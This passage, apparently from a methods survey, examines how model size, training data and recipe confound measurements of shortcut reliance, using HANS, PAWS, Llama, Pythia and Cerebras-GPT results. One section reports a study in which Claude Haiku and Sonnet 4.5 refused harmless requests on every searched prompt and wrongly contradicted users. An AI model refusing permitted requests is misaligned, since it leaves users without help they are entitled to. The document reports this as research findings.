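All 315 questions are counterexamples to the shortcut, so accuracy is given by the second formula above, (1 − s + t)/2, which depends only on the difference between t and s. A score of 50% could come from constant guessing, or from following the shortcut half the time and the rule the other half. PaLM's 1B and 62B models score almost the same, but the 1B model is probably guessing, while the 62B model falls between a smaller model that clearly followed the shortcut and a larger one that mostly followed the rule. With 315 questions, guessing would score between 44.5% and 55.5% about 95%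 of the time, so neither model's score can be distinguished from guessing.

The early fall may have happened because the middle-sized models were the first to learn the shortcut, so it doesn't show that the smallest models were resisting it. A matching set of bets whose outcomes agree with their expected values would help settle this, because a model that guesses would get half of them right, while one that follows the shortcut would get nearly all of them right.

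Controlling the training data doesn't solve this measurement problem. Michaelov and Bergen found that the Pythia models, which share their training text, became less accurate on Hindsight Neglect, as on Memo Trap, both with more parameters and with more training tokens. This is better evidence about size than the PaLM curve, whose smallest model saw far less text. But the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, so the study probably covers only the range of sizes in which models stop guessing and start to use the shortcut.

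The downward trend did not continue in GPT-4 or the largest PaLM model. In PaLM, Wei and colleagues removed it altogether by adding a worked example with its reasoning written out to the prompt. The four models' scores then rose from 54.9% to 56.5%, 90.8% and 97.1%. With the same worked example but no reasoning, they scored 54.0%, 14.0%, 61.3% and 86.7%.

### Remedies

A study should at least exclude models that perform at chance. The researcher should base the cut-off on accuracy on ordinary examples and fix it before looking at the drops. Excluding models narrows the range of sizes and limits the conclusion to models that can do the task. On SST2, excluding GPT2-base leaves a single GPT-2 model, which is too few to show a trend within that family. Exclusion also doesn't deal with unequal starting points above chance.

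Reporting both subsets takes no extra work and would clear up much of the confusion. The same is true of reporting both numbers whenever a result is the difference between them. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller vision-language model had beaten a larger one. Asking both models to reason step by step shrank the gap, partly because the smaller model got worse, as it did in 251 of the cases. The change in the gap alone could suggest that only the larger model had improved.

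The same thing happened with PaLM on Redefine, a task in which the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. With written-out reasoning, accuracy rose with model size instead of staying roughly flat, but the 1B model's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 47.8%, while the 540B model's rose by only about six points. The tests with written-out reasoning also required answers in a set format, so some of the 1B model's errors may be formatting errors.

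Rescaling by starting accuracy can be done in two ways, and both have trouble near chance. Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy gives GPT2-base a relative drop of 0.4% on SST2, so the model still looks almost immune. Dividing by the accuracy above chance gives

0.21 / (50.21 − 50) = 1

so the same model has now lost everything it had. Nothing about its behaviour has changed. For GPT2-large, the second formula gives a loss of 384%, because a model misled by a cue can fall far below 50%. Rescaling is safer among models that are all well above chance. For the OPT models on SST2, the second formula gives losses of 14%, 2%, 20% and 45%, so unequal starting points do not explain the 13B model's larger drop.

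Log-probabilities, which record how strongly a model favours each answer, are more sensitive. One can compute

m = log P(correct answer) − log P(shortcut answer)

for each example and measure how far m falls when the cue appears. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy doesn't change, but in a two-way choice m falls from 2.20 to 0.41. The measure also shows whether a model with 50% accuracy is nearly indifferent or gives confident answers that happen to be right half the time.

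But larger models may also be more confident in general, which affects the measure. Doubling every m doubles the apparent effect of the cue without changing any answers. McKenzie and Lyzhov note a related problem with Prompt Injection, the one prize task scored only by loss, where models can get worse just by becoming more confident in wrong answers. A study that uses log-probabilities should also report how many answers the cue changed, and check whether the trend remains after adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy on ordinary examples.

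Some recent work examines how a model reached its answer instead of comparing accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) audited 2,577 solutions to science problems for shortcuts, using a judge from outside each model family. Shortcut use fell with every new version in the GPT and Gemini Pro families, while in Claude Opus it fell up to version 4.7 and rose in 4.8. The audit compared successive versions rather than models of different sizes, and this method can only find shortcuts that leave a trace in the written solution. Still, it can detect a shortcut that gives the right answer and so causes no drop in accuracy.

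### Matching models on accuracy or loss

Researchers can also compare large and small models that perform equally well in general, for example by stopping the large model's training early. This removes the problem of unequal starting points. But it can also remove part of the effect of size, because increasing a model's size tends to improve its general performance.

The linear equation for reliance, with b for the effect of a tenfold increase in size and c for that of a tenfold increase in tokens, shows how much can disappear. Suppose that, over a limited range, the same two increases lower the loss by v and w. A model ten times as large then reaches the small model's loss with 10^(v/w) times less data, and the slope at matched loss is

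b − c·(v/w)

With b = −1, c = −4 and v = w, this comes to +3. The same models in a fixed-data sweep would show a slope of −1. Because the larger model was stopped early, it trained on less data and missed many of the counterexamples it would otherwise have seen.

If size and data affect reliance only by lowering the loss, b/c equals v/w and the matched slope is zero, however large b is. A flat result at matched loss therefore means that size has no effect beyond its effect on the loss, which is a much weaker finding than size having no effect at all. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern for a different behaviour. One recall ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 in models of every size, but the larger models reached that loss after fewer training examples. Matching those models on loss would hide this advantage of size, which is visible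 when they are matched on training examples.

Effective robustness uses regression to match models on ordinary accuracy. It compares each model's shifted accuracy with the level the baseline predicts from its ordinary accuracy. If greater size raises both accuracies along the baseline, effective robustness does not increase. The measure is reasonable for judging which of two equally accurate networks will stay more accurate in a new hospital, but it doesn't give the total effect of choosing a larger network.

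A Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background does well on ordinary images, so matching models on ordinary accuracy can pair it with a network that has learned a good deal about birds. It would be better to match on accuracy on images where the background gives no information. Small models usually do worse, so a matched pair will often contain an unusually good small model or an unusually poor large one, partly through luck on the test set. Using one sample to match the models and another to measure their reliance on the background keeps that luck out of the comparison.

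## Checking a comparison of two released models for hidden differences

The cheapest way to study model size is to download a small and a large version of the same model, fine-tune both on one task and compare them on a diagnostic set. The shared name suggests that only size differs, but developers often change other things too, and may mention them only in an appendix. Before crediting a difference in shortcut reliance to size, a reader should try to answer these questions about both models:

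1. Which text or images did each model train on, and how much of that material was distinct?
2. How many tokens did each model process in pretraining?
3. How many passes over the data does that come to?
4. Did the training recipe differ, for example in objective, batch size or treatment of capital letters?
5. Did the smaller model learn from the outputs of a larger one, or start from its weights?
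6. How long did fine-tuning last, and how did the researchers decide when to stop?
7. How many runs with different random seeds stand behind each number, and do they repeat pretraining or only fine-tuning?

Few published comparisons do well on all seven checks. A failure matters most when the hidden difference could plausibly produce a gap as large as the one attributed to model size.

### Splitting a gap between size and pretraining

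Tu and colleagues tested four models that make this kind of check possible. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large 340 million. RoBERTa comes in the same two sizes, with ten times as much pretraining text. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the models had these accuracies on HANS, averaged over five seeds:

| | Base | Large | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 16 GB | 62.5 | 71.4 | +8.9 |
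| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 74.1 | 77.1 | +3.0 |
| Effect of pretraining data | +11.6 | +5.7 | |

Size and training data both contribute to the 14.6-point gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, though someone who compared only those two models might attribute all of it to size. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base show that both matter, but the split depends on which is changed first. Going from BERT-base to BERT-large and then to RoBERTa-large attributes 8.9 points to size and 5.7 to data. Going through RoBERTa-base instead attributes 11.6 points to data and 3.0 to size. Size therefore accounts for 61% of the gap if it is changed first and 21% if data is.

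The two answers differ because size and data interact, and the interaction is 3.0 − 8.9 = −5.9 points. Averaging over both orders gives 5.95 points for size and 8.65 for data. That is a reasonable way to divide the total, but the two separate size effects are more informative because no two of these models differ by 5.95 points.

The interaction is probably not due to random variation between fine-tuning runs. The standard deviations over seeds range from 0.6 points for BERT-large to 3.4 for BERT-base, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points for the interaction. The interaction also remains in log-odds, where the size effect is 0.40 for BERT and 0.16 for RoBERTa.

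But all five runs of a model start from the same pretrained weights. If BERT-base came out of pretraining unusually weak, all its runs would inherit the weakness, and adding more fine-tuning seeds would not reveal it. Each of the four models was pretrained only once, so nobody can estimate how much this kind of chance affected the results in the table.

The results also don't show that data mattered more than size, because the amount of text grew tenfold and model size only about threefold. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size, the average size effect of 5.95 points corresponds to about 12 points per tenfold increase, more than the 8.65 points for data.

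The second factor also includes more than data. RoBERTa's developers dropped one of BERT's two pretraining objectives, used much larger batches and trained for longer. The BERT models that Tu and colleagues used also ignored capitalization, unlike their RoBERTa models. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) puts the training compute of RoBERTa-large at 3.2 × 10²¹ operations and that of BERT-large at 1.9 × 10²⁰. The models are nearly the same size, so RoBERTa-large must have processed about 16 times as many tokens. It had only ten times as much text, so it must also have made more passes over its data.

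Tu and colleagues fine-tuned every model for up to 20 passes, but used batches of 32 examples for the base models and 16 for the large ones. The large models were therefore updated twice as often per pass, so the measured effects of size include any effect of this difference.

Finally, overall accuracy on HANS reflects how often the models applied the rule, but it doesn't measure reliance because following the shortcut and guessing can produce the same score.

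### The same models on another shortcut

Increasing model size had opposite effects on BERT and RoBERTa on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on QQP, about 364,000 question pairs from Quora in which questions with the same words are nearly always paraphrases. On the 677 PAWS pairs taken from QQP, accuracy rose from 36.1% for BERT-base to 40.1% for BERT-large but fell from 42.6% for RoBERTa-base to 39.5% for RoBERTa-large.

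The 3.1-point drop may be noise, since its standard error is about 2.3 points. RoBERTa-large's PAWS accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across five seeds. Its accuracy on ordinary QQP questions was also unstable and lower than RoBERTa-base's, so one or more of its fine-tuning runs probably went badly. These results give little support to the idea that size helps RoBERTa on PAWS, but they don't establish that it hurts.

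PAWS accuracy is also hard to interpret. Only 28% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores 28%, while one that guesses at random scores about 50%. A BERT-base network with no pretraining scored 40.6%, higher than the pretrained BERT-base, probably because it guessed more often.

Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS takes more examples to learn. When they fine-tuned models on 11,990 examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to around 90%. HANS sentences come from a few templates, and PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average. A size effect measured on HANS is therefore weak evidence about other shortcuts, even ones that also involve word overlap.

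### Taking the counterexamples away

In the study's most useful experiment, Tu and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data. They ranked the MNLI pairs whose answer is not "entailment" by how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. They then removed increasing numbers of these pairs, starting with those with the most shared words, and fine-tuned the models again. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen pairs.

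Removing random pairs did not change HANS accuracy. Removing counterexamples lowered it for every model, and once 6.4% of the training data had been removed, most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than a network without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest. That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, and only 727 pairs have complete overlap, so most of the removed pairs must have partial overlap. These pairs evidently help as well.

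They ran a smaller version of the test on QQP, with a BERT-base model that they fine-tuned on several datasets at once. Removing 228 counterexamples, about 0.06% of QQP, cut PAWS accuracy from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random QQP pairs cut it only to 44.3%.

So pretraining made these models better at learning from the few fine-tuning examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, rather than teaching them to ignore it. Scores on HANS fit this account. HANS has three kinds of pair, and 85% of the 727 counterexamples belong to the kind in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. BERT-base scored 75.8% on that kind, compared with 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two.

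The size effects of 8.9 and 3.0 points therefore both depend on the counterexamples in MNLI, and removing enough of them would also remove most of the difference between the models. A study should report how many counterexamples the fine-tuning data contain, not only that both models had the same data, because a comparison of the same networks on a dataset with no counterexamples could show no effect of size.

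### Stopping early or late

McCoy and colleagues had earlier measured BERT-base's accuracy on HANS at 53.8%. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from the same kind of model, and they argue that the improvement came mainly from fine-tuning for longer. The 8.7-point difference is almost exactly as large as the effect of model size they found for BERT.

BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on counterexamples to the shortcut took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A researcher who stops training each model when its MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples, and a model that learns from them faster will look less reliant on the shortcut.

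Bandel and colleagues tested the same four models after one pass and after six, using only the rearranged-words pairs from HANS. The table gives median accuracy over six runs.

| Model | Consistent, one pass | Inconsistent, one pass | Consistent, six passes | Inconsistent, six passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3 | 3.6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 | 27.6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 | 9.7 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
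| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 | 81.4 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

BERT-large led BERT-base on shortcut-inconsistent pairs by 24.0 points after one pass and by 24.5 after six. Over the same training, the gap between the two models in HEUR (accuracy on shortcut-consistent pairs minus accuracy on inconsistent ones) shrank from 30.2 points to 3.9, because BERT-base's accuracy on the consistent pairs fell from 97.3% to 62.0%. A reader who saw only HEUR could wrongly conclude that longer training had removed nearly all the benefit of size. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, warn about this weakness in any measure that subtracts one group's accuracy from another's.

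Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 1 estimates how often each model applied the rule. The estimate rises from 1% to 6% for BERT-base and from 19% to 51% for BERT-large, so by this measure the size gap more than doubled. Depending on the measure, the same eight numbers can be used to argue that the effect of size nearly vanished, stayed the same or grew.

RoBERTa is a clearer case because both of its versions stay near 100% on the consistent pairs. The size gap on inconsistent pairs fell from 71.7 points to 15.6 as RoBERTa-base caught up. On the same pairs, the interaction between size and pretraining fell from +47.7 points after one pass, when size helped far more in the model with more pretraining data, to −8.9 after six. (In log-odds it fell from +1.4 to +0.3, so the sign after six passes depends on the scale, but the decrease is large on both scales.) The interaction of −5.9 in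 the four-model table therefore applies to long fine-tuning, and a study that stopped after one pass could have found the opposite.

The trend with size is also uneven. BERT-medium, with 41 million parameters, had a HEUR of 71.2 after one pass, well below the 93.7 of the larger BERT-base. The files for BERT-medium and the two smallest BERT models came from a different uploader than those for base and large, so their pretraining needs a separate check.

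### How many runs, and of what

Fine-tuning runs that score similarly on ordinary test data can score very differently on a test like HANS, so Bandel and colleagues ran each model six times. For BERT and RoBERTa, they used one learning rate for three runs and another for the other three, but the published medians don't show how much the runs varied. The standard deviations in the study by Tu and colleagues are more useful here, because readers can use them to judge whether a three-point gap could be due to variation between runs.

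Error bars can also show how much a score depends on the choice of test questions, rather than how much it varies between training runs. Mikula and colleagues based theirs on the spread of results across 100 random samples of 800 test questions for each model. Such error bars don't reveal whether a network came out of training unusually good or bad, because it will look just as good or bad in nearly every sample.

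### Working out how much data a model saw

If size gaps arise mainly in fine-tuning, differences in pretraining matter less. To find where the gaps arise, Bandel and colleagues took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and ranked them by the probability a group of GPT-2 models assigned them. They then measured the perplexity of other models before any fine-tuning. Perplexity is roughly how poorly a model predicts each word. On the most probable fifth of the sentences, BERT-large had a perplexity 4% lower than BERT-base. On the least probable fifth, it was 15% lower. For RoBERTa, the figures were 8% and 33%. This suggests that the larger models already handled rare patterns better when fine-tuning began, though the evidence is indirect because an unusual Wikipedia sentence is not a counterexample to a shortcut.

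Tokens seen in pretraining are therefore worth checking, and one can often estimate them when a developer reports only size and compute. Since compute is roughly proportional to size times tokens,

tokens ratio ≈ compute ratio / size ratio

The next table applies this check to figures from Clark and colleagues. ELECTRA learns by spotting the words in a text that a small helper network has replaced. XLNet is another pretrained model from the same period.

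| Pair | Size ratio | Compute ratio | Estimated tokens ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, BERT-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ELECTRA-Base, ELECTRA-Large | 3.0 | 48 | 16 |
| ELECTRA-Base++, ELECTRA-Large | 3.0 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| XLNet-Base, XLNet | 3.1 | 59 | 19 |

The two BERT models processed about the same number of tokens in training, so they are well matched in this respect. The two XLNet models differ nineteenfold in tokens processed, which makes the pair nearly useless for isolating the effect of size.

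ELECTRA needs two rows because its base model exists in two versions. In the paper's main experiments, Clark and colleagues trained the base model on 3.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, and the large model on 33 billion tokens that also included web pages and news, so the two differ tenfold in unique data. But the base model they released is Base++, which they trained on the larger corpus for 4 million steps. The Keras documentation page *ElectraBackbone model* nevertheless lists the released base model's training data as Wikipedia and BooksCorpus. A reader who relied on that page, or on the main text of the paper, would get the released model's corpus wrong.

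The two released models share a corpus but differ in more than size, which confounds the comparison. Multiplying steps by batch size gives about 1.0 billion training sequences for Base++ and 3.6 billion for the large model, a ratio of 3.5. At 512 tokens per sequence, that is roughly 16 passes over the corpus for Base++ and 56 for the large model. The large model also had 25% of its words masked for possible replacement, compared with 15% for Base++, and its batches were eight times as large.

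This matters for the study by Bandel and colleagues because their evidence on reading comprehension relies on ELECTRA. They wrote questions that share most of their words with a passage, so that word overlap suggests the passage contains the answer. In one version of the task, where models had to find the answer in the passage or report that there was none, ELECTRA-large beat ELECTRA-base by 17.4 points on the unanswerable questions after six passes. RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base, which was trained on the same 160 GB of text, by 8.0 points. ELECTRA-large's extra pretraining may explain part of the difference between the two gaps. Chance may also explain part of it, because the test has only 174 unanswerable questions.

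Mikula and colleagues use pairs of released models to study one factor at a time in question answering. They compare BERT-base with RoBERTa-base for the volume of data, RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large for size, and BERT-base with ELECTRA-base for the pretraining objective. The size pair is the soundest of the three. The last pair differs in much more than the objective if the ELECTRA model is the downloadable one of Clark and colleagues' two base models, which was trained on four times as many sequences as BERT-base, from a corpus ten times as large.

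On GLUE, a collection of ordinary language tasks, BERT-base averages 80.9 and ELECTRA-Base++ 85.7. ELECTRA-Base, used in the main experiments, had the same corpus and compute as BERT-base and averages 83.5. Of the 4.8-point gap, 2.6 points came with the new objective and 2.2 with more data and longer training. A third model that shares one factor with each of the others can therefore split a confounded gap. The split again depends on the order in which the factors are changed, and the other order can't be checked because there is no BERT-base with the training of ELECTRA-Base++.

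### Small models that learned from large ones

Distillation means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. It can make size look unimportant because the small model has learned partly from a large one. TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, was distilled from BERT-base and averages 80.6 on the GLUE test set, only 0.3 points behind its teacher. Comparing the two by size alone would suggest that size has almost no effect. When Clark and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter BERT from scratch, it scored 7.1 points below BERT-base on the GLUE development set, though it also had far less training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Clark and colleagues rightly count the teacher's compute as part of TinyBERT's.

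Recent model families have the same problem. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The different version numbers are a sign that the models may not have been trained the same way. Meta made the 3B model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing some of its weights), then trained it partly to match the outputs of the 8B and 70B models.

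The study trained each model on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. In one question-answering task, the pattern was that the preferred answer was always "no answer". The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when that share rose from 10% to 90%. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the preferred answers, while KTO and DPO train it to favour good answers over bad ones.

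| Method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −32.0 | −34.9 | −40.2 |
| KTO | −6.3 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| DPO | +0.2 | −6.3 | −1.5 |

The 3B model lost less than the 8B model under all three methods. The 3B model's origin could explain this, and with it the appearance in the KTO and DPO rows that mid-sized models are the most vulnerable. Chance could also explain it, since the study ran each of its 162 combinations of model, dataset, method and share only once. The 8B and 70B models are a better pair to compare, and the 70B model did better under two methods and worse under the third. Shuieh and colleagues call the evidence that larger models are more robust inconclusive.

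They also used the same learning rate for all three sizes within each method. This keeps the recipe nominally constant, but a rate that works well for a 3B model may work badly for a 70B model. A careful study would tune the rate separately for each size, using a rule fixed in advance, and report the result.

### When the generation changes

Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are close in size but differ in nearly everything else. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, with a new tokeniser and different data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on reviews and online comments to which they had added shortcuts. In one case, the word "honestly" appeared more often in Yelp reviews with higher ratings. They then tested the models on reviews with that relationship reversed and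 measured how far macro F1 fell (an average over the rating classes, on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Shortcut | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, the word "honestly" | 0.042 | 0.562 | 0.099 |
| Yelp, synonyms of "honestly" | 0.059 | 0.142 | 0.010 |
| Yelp, formal or casual style | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.251 |
| Emotions, the word "honestly" | 0.320 | 0.110 | 0.229 |
| Beer, opinion of the aroma | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.226 |

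Llama 3 8B had a larger drop than Llama 2 7B on seven of the study's twelve tests and a smaller one on five. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may help a model notice subtle cues, including misleading ones. This is a hypothesis about training data and recipe. The comparison can't establish an effect of size because Llama 3 8B is only a seventh larger than Llama 2 7B.

The two Llama 2 models are the proper size comparison, but the effect of size differs between datasets. The 13B model dropped further than the 7B model on all five Yelp shortcuts, but less on the three Go Emotions shortcuts that depend on particular words. The 13B model's most striking drop, 0.562, is not statistically significant by the study's own test, although the 7B model's drop of 0.042 is. The 13B result must have varied widely between runs, and quoting the average without mentioning this variation would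 suggest that size does dramatic harm.

The study's comparison with BERT has a different weakness because the models differ in training method and output format as well as size. Zhou and colleagues updated all of BERT's weights for 15 passes over the Yelp data, but trained only a small set of added weights in each Llama model for 10 passes. On Go Emotions, they used 15 passes for BERT and 4 for the Llama models. BERT also chose among fixed labels, while the Llama models had to write out a rating. Zhou and colleagues conclude that large language models are more robust than smaller ones, since BERT's drop of 0.310 on the Yelp "honestly" test is much larger than Llama 2 7B's drop of 0.042. With so many differences and so few models, no statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of size. A regression over a large collection of released models can at least attempt such an adjustment.

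## Estimating a size effect from many released models

A researcher can collect results for dozens of released models and regress shortcut reliance on model size. Whether the regression can separate the effect of size from the effect of training data depends on how developers changed the data as they made each series larger. Adding more models doesn't help if all their developers changed the data in the same way.

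### Three kinds of model series

Michaelov and Bergen tested Pythia, a fixed-token series in which EleutherAI trained every model on the same text for about 300 billion tokens. A trend across Pythia's sizes therefore estimates b, the effect of size with data held fixed.

The chip company Cerebras trained each model in its compute-optimal Cerebras-GPT family on about 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest model has 111 million parameters and was trained on about 2.2 billion tokens, while the largest has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens. A trend within this family estimates b + c, the combined effect of size and data.

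Developers of commercial series usually publish neither model sizes nor token counts. Anthropic publishes neither for its Claude models, which it sells in tiers called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, presumably in order of size. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find ordinary prompts that trigger the wrong kind of response. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The search ended with 75 prompts for each model, and the table gives the percentage of these that produced a failure.

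| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 |
| Analysing a problem and ignoring the user's other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 |
| Writing code that nobody needed | 28 | 15 | 32 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Only the top row suggests that reliance on surface features of a prompt falls steadily as models get larger. The search also adapted its prompts to each model, so the three models didn't face the same test. Even a perfectly regular trend would be weak evidence of a size effect, because the training data may have changed from tier to tier in ways that outsiders can't check.

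### Opposite explanations of the same series

A compute-optimal family poses a different problem, because its sizes and token counts are known but still can't be separated. Suppose that three models have the reliance scores below, and that a researcher fits

R = 40 + b·log₁₀(N/1 billion) + c·log₁₀(D/20 billion)

| N | D | Measured R | Predicted R if b = −5, c = +2 | Predicted R if b = +2, c = −5 |
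|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Size reduces reliance and extra data increases it if b = −5 and c = +2, but the effects are reversed if b = +2 and c = −5. Both pairs fit perfectly, as does any other pair that adds up to −3. Fifty more models at 20 tokens per parameter would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate b from c.

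One model with a different ratio of training tokens to parameters would be far more useful, because the two explanations predict different levels of reliance for it. For example, they predict reliance of 42 and 35 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens.

When models depart only slightly from the ratio, a regression can still estimate separate effects for size and data, but the estimates can be very imprecise. If log N and log D have a correlation of r, each coefficient's standard error is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated and varied as widely. At r = 0.99, this factor is about seven.

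### Giving each family its own intercept

Combining several families brings in other differences, such as the corpus, the tokeniser and the training objective. The usual remedy is to give each family f its own intercept:

R = a_f + b·log₁₀ N + c·log₁₀ D

This has the same effect as subtracting each family's average from every variable before fitting the slopes. The slopes then depend only on differences between members of the same family, and anything constant within a family drops out, even if nobody measured it.

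Leaving out the intercepts can reverse a trend. Here are reliance scores for two invented families:

| | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 33 | 30 | 27 | |
| Family B | | 45 | 42 | 39 |

In both families, reliance falls by 3 points with each tenfold increase in size. But a single line fitted to all six models rises by about 1.1 points per tenfold increase, because Family B's models are larger and show more reliance at any given size. Family B's corpus may contain fewer counterexamples, which would explain the greater reliance. Fitting a separate intercept for each family recovers the slope of −3. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The drops for GPT-2 and OPT on film reviews carry the same risk.

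Family intercepts can't remove anything that changes with size within a family. If both invented families are compute-optimal, the slope of −3 is still b + c. A family with only one model adds no information about the effect of size, because its intercept fits that model's score exactly.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies whether models learn that "donated the library the books" is unacceptable English. This is not a shortcut, but the paper's handling of size is a useful example. It tested 14 models: six from Pythia, four from GPT-2, three from LLaMA-2 and one from OLMo. Pythia is such a family, with a shared architecture and shared data, so the paper fitted the size trend on Pythia alone and then compared the other families with it. The correlation between Pythia's word predictions and human judgments rose from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78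 at 12 billion.

At about 7 billion parameters, the correlations were similar across families, at 0.76 for Pythia, 0.78 for OLMo and 0.79 for LLaMA-2. But GPT-2 reached 0.61 with 124 million parameters, while Pythia reached that level at 410 million. A single line fitted to all the models would mix this difference between families into the effect of size. Guo and colleagues used an intercept for each model in a separate analysis of verb frequencies, but that would not solve the problem here, because it treats two LLaMA-2 models as no more alike than a LLaMA-2 model and a GPT-2 model.

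With only a few families, the average slope is uncertain even if each family has many models. Suppose three families have slopes of −6, −3 and 0. The average is −3, but the 95% interval for the average over families of this kind runs from −10.5 to +4.5. With ten families that had the same average and spread, it would run from about −5.1 to −0.9. Testing more sizes within each family gives a more precise estimate of that family's slope but no information about how much other families differ. A regression that treats every model as an independent observation will therefore tend to give an interval that is too narrow.

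A large collection of models can also fail to isolate the effect of size because its best models share several other properties. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, examined more than 200 image classifiers. They counted a model as robust if it was at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted images. Every model that passed on natural shifts was a large network, trained for a long time, and pretrained to match images with captions on some 400 million examples or more. Every model with all four properties also passed, so a regression could not show which of them mattered.

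The 75% threshold also creates some of the association with size, because small models often fall below it. Comparing models within one family is more informative. OpenAI trained several sizes of CLIP on the same 400 million image-caption pairs. Feuer and colleagues found that the ViT-L/14 model kept 93.8% of its accuracy under natural distribution shifts, while the smaller ViT-B/32 kept 76.7%.

### Copying words from the context

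Kukreja and colleagues studied distracting context in both a compute-optimal model family and a fixed-token one. They gave models a short context containing a wrong answer, followed by a factual statement to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is". A model that copies the wrong answer only because it has just appeared is using a simple shortcut. The researchers measured how much the context raised the wrong answer's logit, the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities.

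The study tested seven Cerebras-GPT models and six Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It fitted the increase in the logit as a constant times a power of N, the number of parameters. The table gives the exponents.

| Context | Example | Cerebras-GPT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related fact | "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.135 | −0.089 |
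| Irrelevant fact | "Dolphins are mammals." | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random word | "Telescope." | +0.217 | +0.156 |

In Cerebras-GPT, a model ten times as large copies from false statements 53% less and copies random words 65% more. In Pythia, it copies from false statements 45% less and copies random words 43% more.

On a logarithmic scale the exponents are slopes, so Pythia's exponents estimate b and Cerebras-GPT's exponents estimate b + c. Kukreja and colleagues model only N and do not make this distinction. The Cerebras-GPT exponents are further from zero in all four rows, as expected if size and data have effects in the same direction. Subtracting Pythia's exponents from them gives data effects of −0.072, −0.046, +0.013 and +0.061.

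These differences are small compared with their uncertainty. In every row, at least one family's 95% interval includes the other's estimate. The subtraction also assumes that size has the same effect in both families. Cerebras-GPT's wider range of sizes does not seem to explain the differences, since refitting the published values for models with at least 590 million parameters gives −0.33 for false statements and +0.26 for random words.

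Another check is to pair models of similar size. The table gives the increase in the wrong answer's logit. Token counts for Cerebras-GPT are calculated from its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

| Cerebras-GPT (tokens) | Pythia | False statement: Cerebras-GPT, Pythia | Random word: Cerebras-GPT, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590M (12 billion) | 410M | 6.50, 4.85 | 0.87, 1.68 |
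| 1.3B (26 billion) | 1.4B | 4.54, 3.63 | 1.28, 1.91 |
| 2.7B (54 billion) | 2.8B | 2.46, 2.93 | 1.76, 2.25 |
| 6.7B (134 billion) | 6.9B | 2.77, 2.34 | 1.93, 2.36 |
| 13B (260 billion) | 12B | 2.30, 2.06 | 1.97, 2.78 |

The families differ most in the top row, where Pythia had 25 times as much training data, which suggests that the amount of data has some effect. But in the bottom row the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, and Pythia's figure for random words is still 41% higher. Differences in training recipe could therefore account for much of the gap.

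The developers of both families used the Pile, a public text collection, though Kukreja and colleagues describe the families as having different training data. They treat the agreement between the families as a sign that the pattern is general. The agreement is evidence that the pattern does not depend on one training recipe, but weaker evidence that it would hold with other data.

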